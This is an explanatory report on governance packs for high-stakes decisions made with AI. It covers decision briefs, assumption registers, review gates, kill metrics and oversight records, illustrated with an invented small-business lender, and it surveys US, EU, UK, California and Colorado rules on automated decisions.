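# Decision briefs, review gates, kill metrics and oversight records for high-stakes decisions made with AI

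## What a governance pack is and what goes into it

A governance pack is the set of documents and rules that an organisation prepares for one decision made with artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a decision that an AI system's output informs, recommends or largely settles. Such decisions have legal, financial or organisational consequences, and include whom to lend to, which insurance claims to pay and whether to buy a company. Anyone who reads the pack should be able to find out what the organisation is deciding, who may stop it, which measurements will trigger a stop, and who approved what.

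The pack has four parts. The decision brief is a short document for the decision owner, who signs to accept the risk and answers for the outcome. It contains the options, evidence, assumptions, risks and a recommendation. Its central part is the assumption register, which lists what must be true for the decision to be right and gives the evidence, an owner and a test for each item.

Review gates are fixed points where work may not continue until a named person or body has examined stated evidence and approved. Kill metrics are measurements that the organisation sets in advance, each with a threshold and a date or time window. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the organisation stops using the AI system, or stops the course of action it had chosen, and uses a fallback process until it has met stated conditions for restarting.

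The oversight record names the oversight chain, meaning the people who check and approve decisions and those who can override or halt them, from the reviewer of a single case up to the board. It also holds the decision record, the evidence of what people knew, recommended, approved or overrode, and when.

"Governance pack" is a descriptive label. No law or standard prescribes a pack by that name, although some laws and supervisory texts call for parts of it. Different trades developed its parts for different purposes.

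### An invented lender

An invented example illustrates the parts of a governance pack. A lender receives 400 small-business loan applications a week, and a credit officer spends 45 minutes on each. The lender is considering an AI system that would recommend approval or refusal. The officer would still decide, but the lender expects each review to take 20 minutes instead of 45. Officer time costs $60 an hour, and the system costs $600,000 over 18 months, which the lender counts as 75 working weeks. The lender assumes that at most 2% of the recommendations contain a serious error. To check this, staff would re-review 100 files a week without seeing the first result. A language model helped draft the business case.

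In the business case, saving 25 minutes on each of 400 files a week frees 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. At $60 an hour, that is worth $10,000 a week, or $750,000 over 75 weeks. Subtracting the $600,000 leaves the lender $150,000 better off.

Slightly longer reviews could erase that surplus. The system costs $8,000 per working week, the same as 20 minutes of officer time per file, so the lender only breaks even if reviews fall to 25 minutes, and loses money if officers read more carefully and take 26. The surplus also leaves out the cost of the blind re-review. At 20 minutes a file, re-reviewing 100 files a week costs $2,000, or $150,000 over 75 weeks, which equals the entire surplus. At 45 minutes, which seems more likely for someone working without the recommendation, it costs $337,500. On these figures the project then loses money, unless the lender already pays for such checks from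 another budget.

The sum also leaves out the cost of mistakes. At the assumed ceiling of 2%, eight recommendations a week would contain a serious error, or about 600 over the period. Officers working alone make mistakes too, so only the difference between the two error rates should count, and the lender can't calculate that without knowing its present rate. If the lender still wants the system for another reason, such as quicker answers to applicants, the brief should state that reason so that somebody can test it.

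### How the parts depend on one another

A single assumption can appear in several parts of the pack. In its brief, the lender claims that no more than 2% of recommendations have a serious error. The lender records this claim in the assumption register with an owner and a test, the weekly blind re-review. Because the decision would be wrong if the claim were false, the lender also attaches a kill metric to it. If the error rate in the sample reaches a set level over a stated number of weeks, officers stop using the recommendations. The lender may add a review trigger, a milder threshold that requires a review but not a halt.

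Gates set when the lender first tests the claim. One gate might require results on old files before the system handles any live application, and a later gate might require results from a small trial. The oversight chain names who compiles the weekly figure, who reads it, and who has the authority to halt the system. The decision record holds the proof that they carried out these duties.

If the lender leaves out any of these, the others become much less useful. Tracking an error rate does little good if nobody has the authority to act on it. Managers at a review gate who have no list of assumptions to check will tend to judge the proposal by its presentation.

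The parts of a governance pack can also conflict. Reviewing 400 files a week takes 300 officer hours at 45 minutes each, but about 133 at 20 minutes each. The lender saves money only if it stops paying for the other 167 hours or gives the officers other work, yet the fallback, a return to the 45-minute review, needs those hours back at once. The assumption register is the place to record such a conflict.

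Planners tied assumptions to warning signs long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Assumption-Based Planning*, James Dewar's 2002 book for RAND, traces many unwelcome surprises to the failure of an assumption that leaders had not anticipated or had forgotten they were making. In Dewar's method, planners identify the assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and vulnerable, then choose signposts to watch, actions that shape events, and actions that hedge against failure. A kill metric is a signpost that requires people to respond when it is triggered.

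Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan similarly link an assumption checklist to a chart of checkpoint reviews for new business ventures in *Actively Managing and Redirecting Projects*, a chapter of their book *Discovery-Driven Growth*. According to *Tools for planning new strategic growth initiatives* (2009), a review of the book, managers at such checkpoints must justify each new stage by what they learned in the previous one.

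### Where the parts come from

Review gates come from product development. Robert Cooper, in *The Stage-Gate Model*, dates the first printed use of the term "Stage-Gate" to 1988. His model divides a project into stages and places a gate before each one. At each gate, the project team presents deliverables that it agreed beforehand. Senior managers judge whether the project is ready for the next stage and worth the money, then choose one of four outcomes: go, kill, hold or recycle (send the work back). A "go" also commits budget and staff.

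Cooper recalls in *The Evolution of StageGate* that the idea behind the model came from a senior manager at General Electric's laboratories in Schenectady, New York. The manager told him that developing a product is a series of information-gathering activities, which fill gaps in knowledge and so reduce risk. Each round of funding buys an option to fund the next. A governance pack borrows this approach by having people test assumptions before the organisation commits the next, larger sum.

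Cooper cites surveys in which 88% of US firms that develop new products use Stage-Gate, and about 54% of firms worldwide use it or a similar process. He holds the Stage-Gate trademark in Canada and Europe, so he is not a neutral source, and he says the worldwide figure applies only to physical products, not software. The surveys are good evidence that managers know how to run gates, but they provide no evidence that gates improve decisions made with AI.

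Kill metrics come from stopping conditions for projects. Astro Teller (2016), in *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual*, describes "kill signals" at X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative technology, which he runs. A team agrees on these metrics when a project starts, and should abandon the project if it reaches them or, in many cases, fails to reach them in time. One project, Foghorn, produced carbon-neutral fuel from seawater. The chemistry worked, but the team could see no way to match the price of gasoline within five to ten years. Teller admits that people began to make excuses, such as that a breakthrough might be close, but the project had hit its kill signals and the team shelved it. This is a single case, chosen by the head of the laboratory.

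Six years later Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, popularised the idea as "kill criteria" in *Quit*. She argues that people choose badly when stopping would turn a possible failure into a certain one, so they should write down in advance the conditions under which they will stop. Diana Drake's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* gives the usual form: if by a certain date I have, or have not, reached a certain state, I will quit. Kill criteria are meant to counter escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action because one is already committed to it. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether stopping points reduce this tendency.

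A kill metric keeps Duke's state and date but differs in two ways. The halt can be temporary, since the pack includes conditions for restarting. Also, Duke mostly has in mind someone who can simply quit, whereas in an organisation the person who sees the figure may have no power to stop anything, so the metric needs an oversight chain. Product on Purpose's *Kill criteria / Tripwires*, an entry in an online catalogue of decision methods, distinguishes a tripwire, which sets off a review, from a kill criterion, which ends the commitment. Review triggers and kill metrics follow the same division. The entry also warns that an exact-looking threshold can be a guess turned into a rule, which applies to both.

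The oversight record has its roots in banking and public administration. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk* (2025) revise a text that this international body of banking supervisors first published 25 years earlier. The committee's *General credit risk management* (2026) sets out the current version, under which a bank should have a clear audit trail showing which individuals or committees gave input on a loan and which made the decision. The bank should also designate who has absolute authority to approve credit, and keep files complete enough for a reader to trace the decisions and history of each loan. People independent of the business should review credits and report to the board, a committee with audit responsibilities, or senior managers without lending authority.

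Banking also provides a template for the independent reviewer, who examines the case for a system without having helped build or propose it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Cooper's gatekeepers qualify instead because they control the money. A gate needs both kinds of people, because a reviewer without influence can be ignored and a budget-holder may not know what to ask. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that applied it to a language model would be doing so voluntarily.

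Work on automated decisions in public administration goes back at least to 2004, when Australia's Administrative Review Council published a report on automated assistance in administrative decision-making. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) refers readers to that report and to guidance from two Australian ombudsmen. It is mainly about companies, and its main example is a bank that automates loan approvals.

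In the bank without AI, the board sets strategy, managers turn it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules and use their discretion where the rules run out. In the automated bank, developers and machines replace the front-line staff. Managers must specify objectives far more precisely than they may be used to, nobody exercises discretion towards the customer, and auditors who once asked a person for reasons may find that the system recorded none. Caetano and colleagues therefore give a good reason not to copy an oversight chain from the old organisation chart. The invented lender is less affected because its officers still decide, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could mean that they rarely use their discretion.

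### One-off and repeated decisions

The lender decides once whether to adopt the system. If it goes ahead, it makes 400 loan decisions a week with the system's help, or 30,000 over the 75 weeks. The adoption decision and the loan decisions need different metrics and records.

A one-off decision, such as adopting a system, buying a company or closing a site, offers no run of similar cases from which to calculate an error rate. The useful measurements are therefore milestones, each a state that the organisation should have reached by a given date. Once a company has completed a purchase, there may be little left to halt, so most of the checking has to happen before it signs.

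Repeated decisions, such as those on loans, claims or job applications, take much the same form each time. One wrong refusal is weak evidence about the system, because even a good system makes some errors. The organisation therefore needs to measure the error rate in a sample of decisions over a stated period. Each error may be small, but the same fault can affect many cases before anyone notices. At 400 applications a week, a system whose fault goes unnoticed for four weeks will have handled 1,600 applications in that time.

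Banking rules already treat the two separately. The Basel Committee wants the board or its committee to approve a new product or activity in advance, and the appropriate level of management to approve each credit. The Federal Reserve makes a similar division for models, which are generally validated before first use and monitored afterwards. Stage-Gate covers much less of the second half. Cooper's last stage is the launch, after which the team monitors performance until a formal review, when responsibility passes to routine management. At that point, the lender would still have most of its loan decisions to make.

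| | Adopting the system (one-off) | Deciding each application (repeated) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The decision owner, after the gates | The credit officer, with the system's recommendation |
| What to measure | Review time and savings by a set date | Rate of serious errors in the weekly blind sample |
| What to record | The signed brief, gate approvals and the independent reviewer's objections | The recommendation, the officer's decision, the reason for any override, the name and the time |
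| What a halt means | The lender stops the purchase or roll-out | Officers return to the 45-minute review |

Either decision can go wrong while the other goes well. Suppose the error rate stays below 2% but reviews take 30 minutes. The loan decisions are as sound as the lender hoped, but the purchase is a mistake because it saves $450,000 and costs $600,000. If officers instead review each file in 10 minutes but 6% of the recommendations contain a serious error, the purchase saves $1,050,000, and a board that looked only at the business case would consider it a success despite the errors.

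## Which decisions need a pack and what the rules require

Building a governance pack takes staff time, and most uses of AI do not justify it. US federal agencies' yearly lists of their AI uses contained 2,133 entries for 2024. Roughly 16% of them, about 340, fell into the category that required stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. An organisation therefore has to identify which decisions need a pack before writing briefs.

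Some legal rules require parts of a pack regardless of how risky the organisation thinks a decision is. Most of these rules protect the people the decision is about. Many decisions that could badly damage the organisation itself fall outside these rules, so it also needs its own procedure for choosing which decisions need a pack.

### A sorting procedure

The organisation first lists every decision that an AI system's output reaches, including those where staff consult a general chatbot on their own initiative. For each decision it answers five questions:

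1. How large is the effect on one person or organisation if the decision is wrong?
2. Can anyone reverse the decision, how quickly, and at whose expense?
3. How many people or organisations does it affect?
4. How many errors will build up before somebody notices and stops them?
5. How far does the AI output settle the result?

A large effect that is hard to reverse should call for a full pack on its own. The answers shouldn't be added into a single score, because a low answer could then cancel a high one. For example, buying a company happens once and may affect few outsiders, but a bad purchase is expensive and hard to undo. Canada's federal government also considers how reversible and lasting the effects are when it sorts its automated systems into four impact levels.

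If each effect is small or easy to reverse, the organisation can multiply the harm per error by the number of errors likely to build up. If the total exceeds a threshold the board set in advance, the organisation prepares a full pack. Otherwise, an entry in the list with a named owner is enough. No law sets this threshold, so the board will have to defend it as a judgement.

The last question mainly helps the organisation decide where to put its effort. If people nearly always follow the output, results depend on the system's error rate, so kill metrics and blind checks matter most. If a language model only summarises papers for a board, more depends on the brief, because somebody has to compare the summary with the papers. The organisation should repeat the sorting whenever the use of a system changes, because a tool that staff bought to order a queue can end up deciding who gets an answer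 at all.

The invented lender's loan decisions need a full pack. A wrong refusal can leave a small firm without money it needs, and a wrong approval can cost the lender the unpaid balance. A refused applicant can ask again but may have missed a payroll by then, and the lender can't easily recall money it has paid out. The system would handle 30,000 applications over the 75 weeks. If 2% of its recommendations were seriously wrong, which is the assumed ceiling, officers would receive 32 of them in four weeks. At 6%, they would receive 96. The lender can't know how many of those would turn into wrong decisions until it has run a trial, because that depends on the officers.

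Buying the system is also an AI-assisted decision, because a language model helped draft the business case. Laws on automated decisions do not cover that use, because a business case is not a decision about an applicant or an employee. The sorting procedure still applies, and its result depends on the size of the lender and whether the contract allows early cancellation. A loss of $600,000 may be serious for a small lender and minor for a large one.

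### The US federal test

US federal agencies must apply a test from the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House memorandum with the number M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" if an agency relies on its output as a "principal basis" for what it decides or does, and the result has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

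- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

For rights and access, the definition covers an "entity" as well as an individual, so a small company's access to credit counts. An AI use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

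The memorandum also lists 15 purposes for which agencies must presume AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for their actions. Several concern physical danger: safety-critical infrastructure, the movement of robots and vehicles, attack and active defence, hazardous chemicals or biological agents, and the design or testing of equipment whose failure would endanger people. Others concern the state's power over individuals, including many law-enforcement uses, risk assessments of foreign nationals, biometric identification in public places, limits on protected speech, sanctions and trade controls, and access to government buildings. The remaining purposes are health care, federal services and benefits (including loans), federal employment, and translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision.

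An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. The intelligence agencies are exempt from these requirements, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

For high-impact uses, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven minimum practices. They must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment that an official signs, and monitor performance. They must also train operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a human review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. An agency that does not comply must safely stop using the AI function.

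Pilot programmes are exempt if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track the certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to choose. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

The exemption makes sense because an agency can learn things from a small trial that tests on old files won't show. But the memorandum gives no figure for "limited". An agency that relies on the exemption should set its own cap on cases and an end date in the brief. Otherwise, the pilot may keep handling real cases without the tests that would show whether it works.

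Outside a pilot, the chief AI officer can waive a practice only after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew that finding every year and may not delegate the task.

Whether a use of AI counts as high-impact depends largely on how an agency reads "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal human resources policy, issued its reading for hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM concluded that AI is usually not high-impact when used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or study hiring metrics. OPM argues that a decision has its own justification if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI-assisted work,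 but that human oversight alone would not be enough.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicant evaluation. He told FedScoop that a tool which summarises a candidate and makes a recommendation will probably strongly influence who gets the job, yet the agency does not have to apply the minimum practices to it. He added that agencies had often reasoned similarly in their latest inventories, treating a tool as not high-impact if it did not directly make the decision.

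OPM's reading has some support in a footnote to the memorandum, which allows for AI to be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the result. That reading holds only if the independent review takes place, and an agency that skips the minimum practices may have little evidence that it does. The lender's officers, for example, would meet OPM's condition by checking an applicant's accounts before adopting a recommendation. But the lender expects to save 25 minutes a file, and if those are the minutes officers currently spend checking accounts, the recommendation will have replaced the review that was supposed to justify the decision.

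### Scores and human involvement in Europe

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

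A literal reading of "solely" would exclude almost any process that involves a person. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied an unfavourable score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, and the agency described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it produced scores and its customers made the decisions.

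The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

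The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. The invented lender would use its own system's recommendations and could explain both the recommendation and the refusal, so the argument about a gap is weaker. Still, a court that asked whether officers "draw strongly" on the recommendations would want to know how often they depart from them. If officers almost never do, the lender should not count on their signatures to keep it outside Article 22. The regulation protects people rather than companies, so an application from a sole trader is more likely to fall under it than one from a limited company.

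The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but changed its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also lifts the general restriction on solely automated decisions, except where they draw on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British law therefore puts more weight on what happens after the decision, and a lender there needs someone in its oversight chain who can reopen a case.

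### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that build and use "high-risk" systems. These systems either serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, public benefits and judging the creditworthiness of individuals, or are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys and lifts. A system with a listed purpose can avoid the high-risk label if it does only minor or preparatory work and does not materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people.

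Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The Act also names automation bias as a tendency overseers should remain aware of.

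Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The Act gives no error rate at which this duty to suspend begins, but a kill metric can supply one.

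Article 27 requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge individuals' creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
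- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they face
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The lender must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Much of this belongs in a decision brief anyway, but a brief that covered only the lender's costs and savings would not satisfy the article.

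The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A lender that buys its system now for 18 months will probably be using it in December 2027. If it accepts sole traders in the EU, it should ask the vendor before signing whether the system will meet Article 14.

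### US bank guidance on models

For 15 years, US banks followed supervisory letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the revised guidance that defines effective challenge. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should assess credit-scoring models.

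The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules. A bank judges how material a model is by the model's purpose and exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. The bank may only need to identify and monitor immaterial models, but material ones require more rigorous oversight.

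A bank with an urgent need may start using a model before it has finished validating it, or checking that it performs as expected. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to those concerned and add controls, such as limits on use. Like the federal pilot exemption, this lets a system pass a review gate before the evidence is complete. Both exceptions should include a deadline for providing the missing evidence.

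Although the guidance is not enforceable, supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The exclusion of generative and agentic AI may change. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI models, including those two kinds.

A small lender could use the guidance as a checklist, but a pack based only on it would tend to undercount wrong refusals. The agencies define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, and when a bank wrongly refuses a sound business, the bank loses some interest while the business may lose much more. The lender should therefore count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately in its blind re-review.

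### California and Colorado

Regulations from California's privacy agency apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses covered by the rules must notify people beforehand, explain their use of the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

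The other is a law on discipline and dismissal, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill a year before. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he called that bill's restrictions overly broad and argued that the privacy regulations would already cover some of the same issues.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must also receive written notice that the employer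 relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated its output.

National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the statute leaves "primarily relies" undefined and predicts litigation over it. Employers have a reason to keep evidence in the meantime, because once an official shows in an enforcement case that an employer used such a system, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for one dismissal but could add up if an employer used the same faulty process on hundreds of people.

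Colorado sets a lower threshold. Its 2024 AI law never took effect in its original form. Governor Jared Polis signed its repeal and replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when an automated output "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person, in areas that include lending, insurance, jobs and housing. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, and the Act lists "recommending" as one way of doing so. The Act doesn't cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, or tools for fraud prevention.

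In Colorado, organisations must tell people beforehand that they use such technology. After an adverse outcome, they have 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, training for the task and enough information to understand the output. They must also consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's answer. These reviewer requirements can serve as a job description for anyone in an oversight chain, including outside Colorado.

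The state's attorney general must write rules to fill in the details. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) describes two competing tests of material influence that the office sought comments on. Under the test that is stricter for businesses, the office would presume influence whenever the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the outcome agreed with it. An organisation could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output.

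That evidence would be expensive for the invented lender. An officer who studies the full file and records a decision before seeing the recommendation will need close to the present 45 minutes, and the business case fails once reviews take longer than 25. The lender could do this for a sample of files and learn a good deal about its officers, but the sample would not prove that they decided the other cases independently. The lender would do better to accept that the Act applies to applications from individuals and prepare the notices.

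Buying the system from a vendor would not change this. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that under interim draft rules the state issued on 6 October, whoever makes the consequential decision keeps the deployer's duties. Lenders can use a notice under federal credit law in Colorado too, if it contains what the state requires. Financial firms at a hearing on 26 October still complained of duplicate or conflicting duties, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Others disputed whether an output should count as an influence when a person independently reaches the same result. The rules were not yet final on 3 November, and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the Act.

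### The rules side by side

The rules differ most on how much an AI output must influence a decision before they apply. Colorado's rule applies when the output is a more than minimal factor, the federal memorandum when it is a principal basis, and California's privacy regulations when the decision is made without real human involvement. The same recommendation to the same officer can therefore fall under one rule and outside another. An organisation that works in several places can avoid keeping several packs by building one to the lowest threshold, but it will then send more notices than some places require.

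| Rule | Whom it binds | Part of the pack it touches | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies, with exceptions for intelligence and national security | Decision brief, review gates, halt | 3 April 2025; minimum practices due by 3 April 2026 |
| GDPR Article 22, with the SCHUFA ruling | Organisations that handle personal data under EU law | Oversight chain | 25 May 2018; ruling of 7 December 2023 |
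| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, rules on automated decisions | Organisations that handle personal data under UK law | Oversight chain | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Oversight chain, means of halting | 2 December 2027 (listed purposes); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversight chain, halt, decision record | The same two dates |
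| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers in personal credit and in life and health insurance | Decision brief | 2 December 2027 |
| US guidance on model risk | Nobody strictly; mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets | Independent reviewer, review gates, kill metrics | 17 April 2026 |
| California privacy regulations on automated decisions | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Oversight chain | 1 January 2027 |
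| California SB 947 | Employers in California, public and private | Oversight chain, decision record | 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers doing business in Colorado | Oversight chain, decision record | 1 January 2027, unless the xAI lawsuit delays it |

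## Writing the decision brief

The US federal rules on high-impact AI provide an official model for a decision brief. Before an agency deploys such a system, the Office of Management and Budget requires an impact assessment with seven contents:

1. the intended purpose and the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis
2. the quality of the data and the capability of the model, including how the agency collected and prepared the data and whether they suit the purpose
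3. the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the effects of not using AI, and planned measures against harm
4. a schedule for reassessment, with procedures for reassessing after a significant modification
5. the direct costs and any expected savings
6. the comments of an independent reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development
7. the signature of the person who accepts the risk

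When someone decides whether to accept the risk, the agency must show them the reviewer's comments, so they can't sign and later claim they didn't know about the objections.

The list leaves out alternatives, the legal basis and the measurements that would require stopping the system, all of which a decision owner needs. It also guarantees a place only for the reviewer's doubts. A brief with twelve fields fills these gaps.

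| Field | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Modernise lending with AI" | One sentence with the choice, its scope and its duration |
| Decision owner | "The steering committee" | One named person who has the authority to refuse |
| Options | The proposal or "do nothing" | The present process, an improvement without AI, a narrower use of AI, and the proposal |
| Expected benefit | "Cuts review time by more than half" | The gain over the present process, and the point at which it disappears |
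| Evidence | "Proven across the industry" | Each result, who produced it, and how closely the test resembled the planned use |
| Assumption register | "Staff will adapt" | Claims that could turn out false, each with evidence, an owner and a test |
| Who may be harmed | "Low risk" | Each group, the harm it faces, the likely number of people and how they can complain |
| Legal basis | "Legal consulted" | The question, the answer, the lawyer's name, and the advice itself as an attachment |
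| Costs | The vendor's price | The price plus checking, training, the fallback and early cancellation |
| Dissent | "None" | The objection in the objector's own words, with the owner's reply |
| Kill metrics | "We will monitor performance" | A measurement, threshold, time window and the person who halts the system |
| Next review | "Regularly" | A date, and the events that would bring it forward |

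### Options, benefits and costs

Caetano and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether to use AI for a task before asking how. A brief that compares the AI system only with doing nothing does not answer the first question, because it counts any improvement the organisation could have made more cheaply without AI as a benefit of the system.

For the invented lender, each minute that officers save per file is worth $400 a week, or $30,000 over the 75 weeks. A better application form that saved five minutes would be worth $150,000, as much as the surplus in the business case for the AI system. The lender might find that no form saves five minutes, but it should check before spending $600,000.

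The decision owner can use the same figure to test the benefit. With the blind re-review at 45 minutes a file, the total cost is $937,500. Officers must save more than 31 minutes per file to cover that cost, which means finishing each review in under 14 minutes. The decision owner should know this before signing, because an officer with 14 minutes has little time to look beyond the recommendation.

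### Evidence

The writer of the evidence entry should separate the organisation's own measurements from vendor claims and guesses. Buyers often can't inspect a vendor's model or training data. When agencies can't, the Office of Management and Budget tells them to query the system and observe its outputs, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results. If the lender sends old files to a vendor, it should withhold the outcomes so the vendor can't tune the system to them.

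Old files are also incomplete, because they show which approved borrowers repaid but not whether the firms the lender refused would have. Repayment records can reveal wrong approvals, but very few wrong refusals. To estimate wrong refusals, experienced officers would have to re-review a sample of refused files without seeing the first decision, and the result would still be a judgement, not a known outcome. The brief should therefore mark the evidence on refusals as weaker.

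### Harm, dissent and the next review

Caetano and colleagues warn, based partly on conversations with people who work in risk and compliance, that organisations tend to underestimate or at least under-report risk wherever the assessment leaves room for discretion. This tendency is a good reason to have someone other than the proposer write the entry on who may be harmed.

An entry of "none" under dissent may mean that everyone agreed or that nobody asked, so the author should list the people consulted. Objectors should write their own entries, since a proposer who paraphrases an objection will often soften it.

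Some changes should trigger a review before its scheduled date. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to reassess a system after a "significant modification", which includes any change to the software or the conditions of use that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. For instance, if the lender began using its system for larger loans, its tests on small loans would no longer support the decision.

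### The premortem and the assumption register

An assumption belongs in the register if the decision owner would choose differently on learning it was false. Proposers often miss such assumptions because they have spent months explaining why the plan will work. A premortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, helps find them. The leader tells the team that the project has failed badly, and each person privately writes down reasons for the failure. The members then take turns reading out their reasons until all of them are listed. Because everyone writes before anyone speaks, a junior officer's reason gets onto the list even if a director disagrees with it.

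Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, but its experiments don't support so strong a claim. People gave longer explanations, with more specific events, when they treated an outcome as certain. Whether they placed the event in the past or the future made little difference. The experiments didn't test whether the reasons people gave later proved correct.

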